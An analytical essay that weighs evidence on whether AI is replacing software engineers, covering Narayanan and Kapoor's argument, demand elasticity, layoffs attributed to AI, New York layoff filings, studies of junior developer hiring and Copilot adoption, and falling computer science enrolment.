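Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case against mass replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare the work to a sandwich. Their argument has three premises:

1. Software engineering consists of deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody has checked and will answer for.
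2. AI compresses the middle layer, execution, and has already done most of this.
3. Deciding and delivering resist automation for reasons that better models alone won't remove.

They conclude that even instant, perfect execution would change little, so mass layoffs won't follow once AI reaches some level of ability.

The first premise describes the occupation as a whole better than it describes every job in it. A junior engineer often receives a well-defined piece of code to write, while a senior engineer decides how the system should work. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) used an AI model to score job descriptions from before 2023 and found that coding and closely related work made up 47% of a software engineer's described duties, with a somewhat higher share in junior positions.

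Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that jobs consisting mostly of execution are vulnerable. US statistics have long separated programmers, who mainly write code to other people's plans, from software engineers. The number of programmers has been falling for years. By 2022, they made up 0.29% of American workers, compared with 1.37% for software developers, according to *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026). AI could therefore eliminate many jobs at the bottom of the profession even if the argument is right about the rest.

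The second premise depends on how much of the work is execution. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper which found that estimates of the time developers spend coding range from 9% to 61% across studies. If coding became instant and a firm wanted no extra software, Amdahl's law implies that it would still need 91% of its engineers at the low estimate and 39% at the high one.

One argument that AI isn't replacing software engineers is that it has already made most of the possible savings in execution without causing mass layoffs. But the evidence its proponents cite suggests that execution still takes a lot of human time. In a study of open-source developers, only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' commits, and the programmer Simon Willison is mentally exhausted by 11am from supervising agents. More reliable models would need less supervision, so they could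 still save a good deal of work.

The third premise matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can delegate it, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps getting more complex. As for delivery, they think today's AI is too unreliable for a company to ship critical code that nobody understands. Even if AI becomes reliable enough, society can keep people accountable through liability law, regulation and professional norms.

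However, agents are already taking on parts of both outer layers. An agent given a high-level instruction has to fill in much of the specification itself. Agents also write and run tests, and the company that ordered its engineers to double their output handed much of its code review to AI. Anthropic uses automated systems to monitor its agents in operation. These systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a person. They look for dangerous behaviour, not ordinary bugs, but they show how a company can keep people in charge while software does nearly all the checking.

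Narayanan and Kapoor expect future software engineers to resemble crane operators. A crane needs an operator, but one operator can lift what once took a gang of labourers. Their argument gives good reasons to expect that some engineers will remain, but we can't tell from it how many.

### How much more software would people buy?

The number also depends on demand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to sell so much better that companies might need more engineers. Suppose AI makes each engineer 1.5 times as productive and the price of software falls in proportion. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If it stays constant, the number of engineers is multiplied by:

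1.5<sup>*e* − 1</sup>

Employment falls by 18% with an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same with an elasticity of 1, and rises by 50% with an elasticity of 2.

History suggests that demand for software responds strongly when programming becomes more efficient, since the number of American programmers grew from almost none in 1950 to millions while programming became vastly more efficient. Crane and Soto think a strong response is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products, but that nobody can tell in advance. The recent surge of new apps hasn't raised total use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have many processes to automate. This is plausible, but they cite no data that test it.

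Other professionals might also meet some of the demand. A lawyer with a coding agent could build legal software without hiring an engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor would bet against this on a large scale, because people had similar hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but the lack of skilled judgment turned out to be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of writing code.

### If AI matches the best experts

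Some forecasters expect AI to become good enough to make the decisions as well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He argues that AI advances fastest where it can check its results, as it can in mathematics and in much of AI research. Once AI automates that research, several years of progress could fit into one, and the resulting systems would be far more general.

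Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects this to take longer. He told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that his median forecast for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up so dramatically within three years, because he doubts better AI can keep getting so much more out of the same computing power and data.

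If either forecast is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about decisions eventually fails, because people can't move on to harder decisions if AI makes every decision better than they do. Their argument about accountability could still hold, but it would then be a prediction about law and politics.

Patel's evidence is weakest on deciding what to build. A proof is right or wrong, but a company may need a year to discover that it built something customers didn't want. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't be his video editor. He expects this to change because methods invented for one kind of task, such as translation, have repeatedly worked for others.

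### Layoffs credited to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three large rounds of job cuts from 2026 that companies or reporters had linked to AI.

| Company | Cuts | Reason the chief executive gave | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, February | 4,000 | AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller teams | Staff numbers had more than tripled during the pandemic, and the company was under heavy financial pressure |
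| Snap, April | About 1,000 | Mainly AI, which he said generated 65% of new code | An activist investor was demanding savings, shares had fallen over 30% in the year, and Snap had made a loss every full year since listing in 2017 |
| Intuit, May | 3,000 | Too many layers of management and "coordination-heavy roles" | The company announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI alongside the cuts, so reporters connected the two |

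They call such stories classic AI washing, and the label fits Snap fairly well. If AI had made programmers redundant, the cuts should have fallen on programming jobs across the company, but about 150 of them were in various roles in the augmented-reality division. Intuit's chief executive said of its layoffs that "none of it had to do with AI", so the press supplied that explanation.

Block is harder to judge. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI, but that is one employee's view. Financial pressure and AI can also both contribute to layoffs, because a company that needs to save money may cut more jobs if it believes AI will do some of the work. To find out whether that belief was right, an outsider would need to know how much Block's remaining engineers produced and whether the company later rehired.

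A chief executive's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence either way on whether AI is replacing software engineers. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because stakeholders view it more favourably than financial constraints.

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world. Of these, 21% had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones for the same reason. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put into use.

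Layoffs made in anticipation of AI differ from AI washing because the manager sincerely expects AI to do the work, and that expectation causes the layoffs. The expectation isn't evidence that AI can do the work, though. The manager may have formed it by reading AI companies' announcements, so exaggerated capability claims can lead to layoffs.

Survey results also look very different depending on whether they count firms or jobs. In this survey, 60% of executives had made some cuts in anticipation of AI, while the planned cuts in the financial executives' survey came to 0.4% of jobs. Both figures can be right if many firms each cut a few positions. The share of firms making cuts also varies by industry. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Goldman Sachs bankers thought 11% of their client companies were cutting staff because of AI, but 31% of those in technology, media and communications.

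### One ticked box in New York

Employers in New York State have to notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks the box must name the technology. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none ticked it. State officials told Narayanan and Kapoor that one company, the coffee company Nespresso, had done so by late May 2026. Its notice covered 46 of the about 25,000 workers who lost their jobs in the period.

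The true share is probably higher, because employers might expect ticking the box to bring bad publicity and extra costs. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg that employers face "real reputational risk" if they blame AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). SHRM, an association for personnel managers, reported a proposal that would also have required employers to offer training to workers they laid off because of AI. The question is ambiguous too, since a company that cuts jobs because it expects to use AI next year could honestly leave the box empty.

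The form misses many job losses. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) explains that the rule exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and layoffs below a minimum size. A firm that simply stops hiring doesn't have to file anything. The 25,000 workers also come from every trade, so the filings are especially weak evidence about software engineers.

Companies have an incentive to tell investors that AI is behind their layoffs and to leave AI out of their state filings. So announcements probably overstate AI's role in layoffs, and the New York figures probably understate it.

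### Young developers

If AI is reducing how many engineers firms need, the effect should appear first in hiring, because firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After generative AI became widespread, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. Employment of software developers in that age group has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that employment of older developers in the same firms grew by 6% to 12%.

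Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks that affect a whole firm, such as falling sales. They also found the decline concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. Both points favour AI as the cause. However, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a rival explanation based on how age groups turn over, in which some apparent losses among young workers come from a general slowdown in hiring.

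Suppose a firm has 100 developers of each age from 22 to 25 and hires 100 people aged 22 every year. If it cuts hiring by 20% for three years, three of those age groups will shrink to 80, leaving 340 young developers instead of 400, a fall of 15%. The number aged 26 and over will keep growing as before, because everyone who turns 26 in those years was hired before the cut. The firm will appear to have chosen older workers over younger ones, even though it only slowed its hiring.

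The slowdown can explain the whole result only if it was also sharper in exposed occupations such as software. There are good reasons to think it was. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive. Crane and Soto note that advertised jobs for software developers fell by more than 50% over 2022 and 2023. AI coding tools were far weaker then than they are now.

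### Is the occupation shrinking?

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, used a monthly government survey to track total employment of "coders", meaning people in jobs for which programming is an important skill. Coders make up about 3.7% of American workers. Their employment grew by nearly 5% a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards.

Crane and Soto then calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. This removes the effect of a slump in, say, software publishing. Coder employment growth still slowed by about 3 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 500,000 fewer jobs over three years. They don't conclude that AI eliminated those jobs, partly because many of those people would have found other work.

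The timing doesn't fit an AI explanation well. The gap widened significantly only in mid-2024, and a statistical test for abrupt changes put the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The result also lost statistical significance in about half the tests when Crane and Soto somewhat broadened or narrowed their definition of a coder. On the other hand, they found a similar slowdown in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should matter less. AI may well have slowed the occupation's growth, but the occupation hadn't shrunk.

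### An experiment by accident

Raymond and Dillon's study, published in November 2026, is the strongest evidence that AI itself reduces hiring. They followed 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of American programmers, to June 2025. All the firms already managed their code on GitHub and reviewed their contracts on a schedule set before GitHub launched its AI assistant, Copilot, for companies in January 2023. Adopting Copilot was easiest during a review, when the lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting, so the schedule made some firms adopt earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

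A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The reviews had led about a fifth of the reviewed firms to adopt Copilot. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference in hiring comes from those firms, which implies that their quarterly technical hiring fell by about 29%.

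The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% difference is statistically significant. Raymond and Dillon also tested other explanations. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring. Reviews after the launch didn't reduce the hiring of accountants, whereas a general hiring freeze would have.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% in the firms that adopted because of a review, with no detectable fall for experienced ones. Raymond and Dillon write the amount of labour a firm needs from any group of workers as:

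*L* = *mT*/*a*

Here *T* is the firm's total software work, *m* is the share assigned to the group, and *a* is how much each worker gets done. A smaller *T* reduces the firm's need for junior and senior engineers in the same proportion, so the difference between the two groups must come from *m* or *a*. AI may speed up junior engineers' tasks more, or senior engineers may use it to do work they once gave to junior engineers.

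The firms didn't lay people off. Departures didn't rise significantly, and total technical staff fell by a statistically insignificant 1.6% in the first year. A firm that hires a small fraction of its workforce each year can cut hiring sharply for some time before its size changes much.

Copilot explains only part of the wider slump in hiring. Average technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on which firms they assume it affected. Hiring also slowed at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7% of staff a month to 1.8%.

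Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. A finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring might appeal to customers who want to save money, but it is otherwise mostly bad publicity, so it isn't clear which result Microsoft would prefer. A bigger limitation is that Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions during this period. Agents that carry out whole tasks could reduce hiring more, or affect senior engineers too.

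A June 2026 report by Ramp and Revelio Labs seems to contradict this. It covered more than 21,500 US companies and found that those spending more on AI had increased total staff by about 10% and junior hiring by about 12%, according to 商傳媒's *ChatGPT衝擊：美國年輕軟體開發者就業銳減* (2026). But companies that are growing anyway may spend more on AI. Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of Copilot had been hiring more before its launch, so a simple comparison between adopters and other firms makes AI look better for jobs than it is.

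Junior hiring has also fallen sharply in South Korea. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that job postings in information technology fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% of postings were for entry-level positions. It adds that a causal link to AI is hard to establish.

### Fewer computing students

US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released in October. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students doesn't explain the fall.

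Students have reason to hesitate before studying computer science. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult job market for new graduates, especially in software development. But students who started in autumn 2026 will mostly graduate in 2030, so they are also choosing based on what they expect AI to do by then. The enrolment figures are therefore better evidence that people believe the predictions about AI than that those predictions are true.

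If the predictions are wrong, employers could run short of engineers. Firms that hire few juniors now will have fewer experienced people to promote later. The occupation could then shrink because too few people trained for it, even if AI replaced nobody.

### What would show replacement

Each meaning of "replace" needs its own test, and most of the obvious signs have other possible causes.

| Claim | Observation that would show it | What else to rule out |
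|---|---|---|
| AI does engineers' tasks | People accept and use work that AI has done, as already happens with much code | People redoing the work or spending as long checking it |
| AI does the whole job | For many months, an agent takes vague requests, decides what to build, releases it and repairs failures, and the employer is as satisfied as with a good engineer | Colleagues quietly doing the hard parts |
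| AI lets firms employ fewer engineers | Firms that adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their growth end up with fewer engineers than similar firms, produce as much software and don't rehire | Falling sales, earlier over-hiring and work moved to contractors |
| AI shrinks the occupation | The number of engineers falls for several years while demand for software is healthy, and their pay falls too | High interest rates, new job titles and a shortage of graduates |

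Pay can help explain why an occupation is shrinking. If AI is reducing demand for engineers, their pay should fall along with their numbers, whereas a shortage of graduates should push pay up. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average pay around 2022, though a shift towards older, better-paid staff could have hidden one.

Researchers could also apply Raymond and Dillon's method to newer products. Software companies often sell upgrades at scheduled contract reviews, so researchers could compare firms that got coding agents early with those whose reviews came later. Two or three years of data would show whether the fall in junior hiring spreads to experienced engineers and whether it eventually reduces the total number of engineers firms employ.
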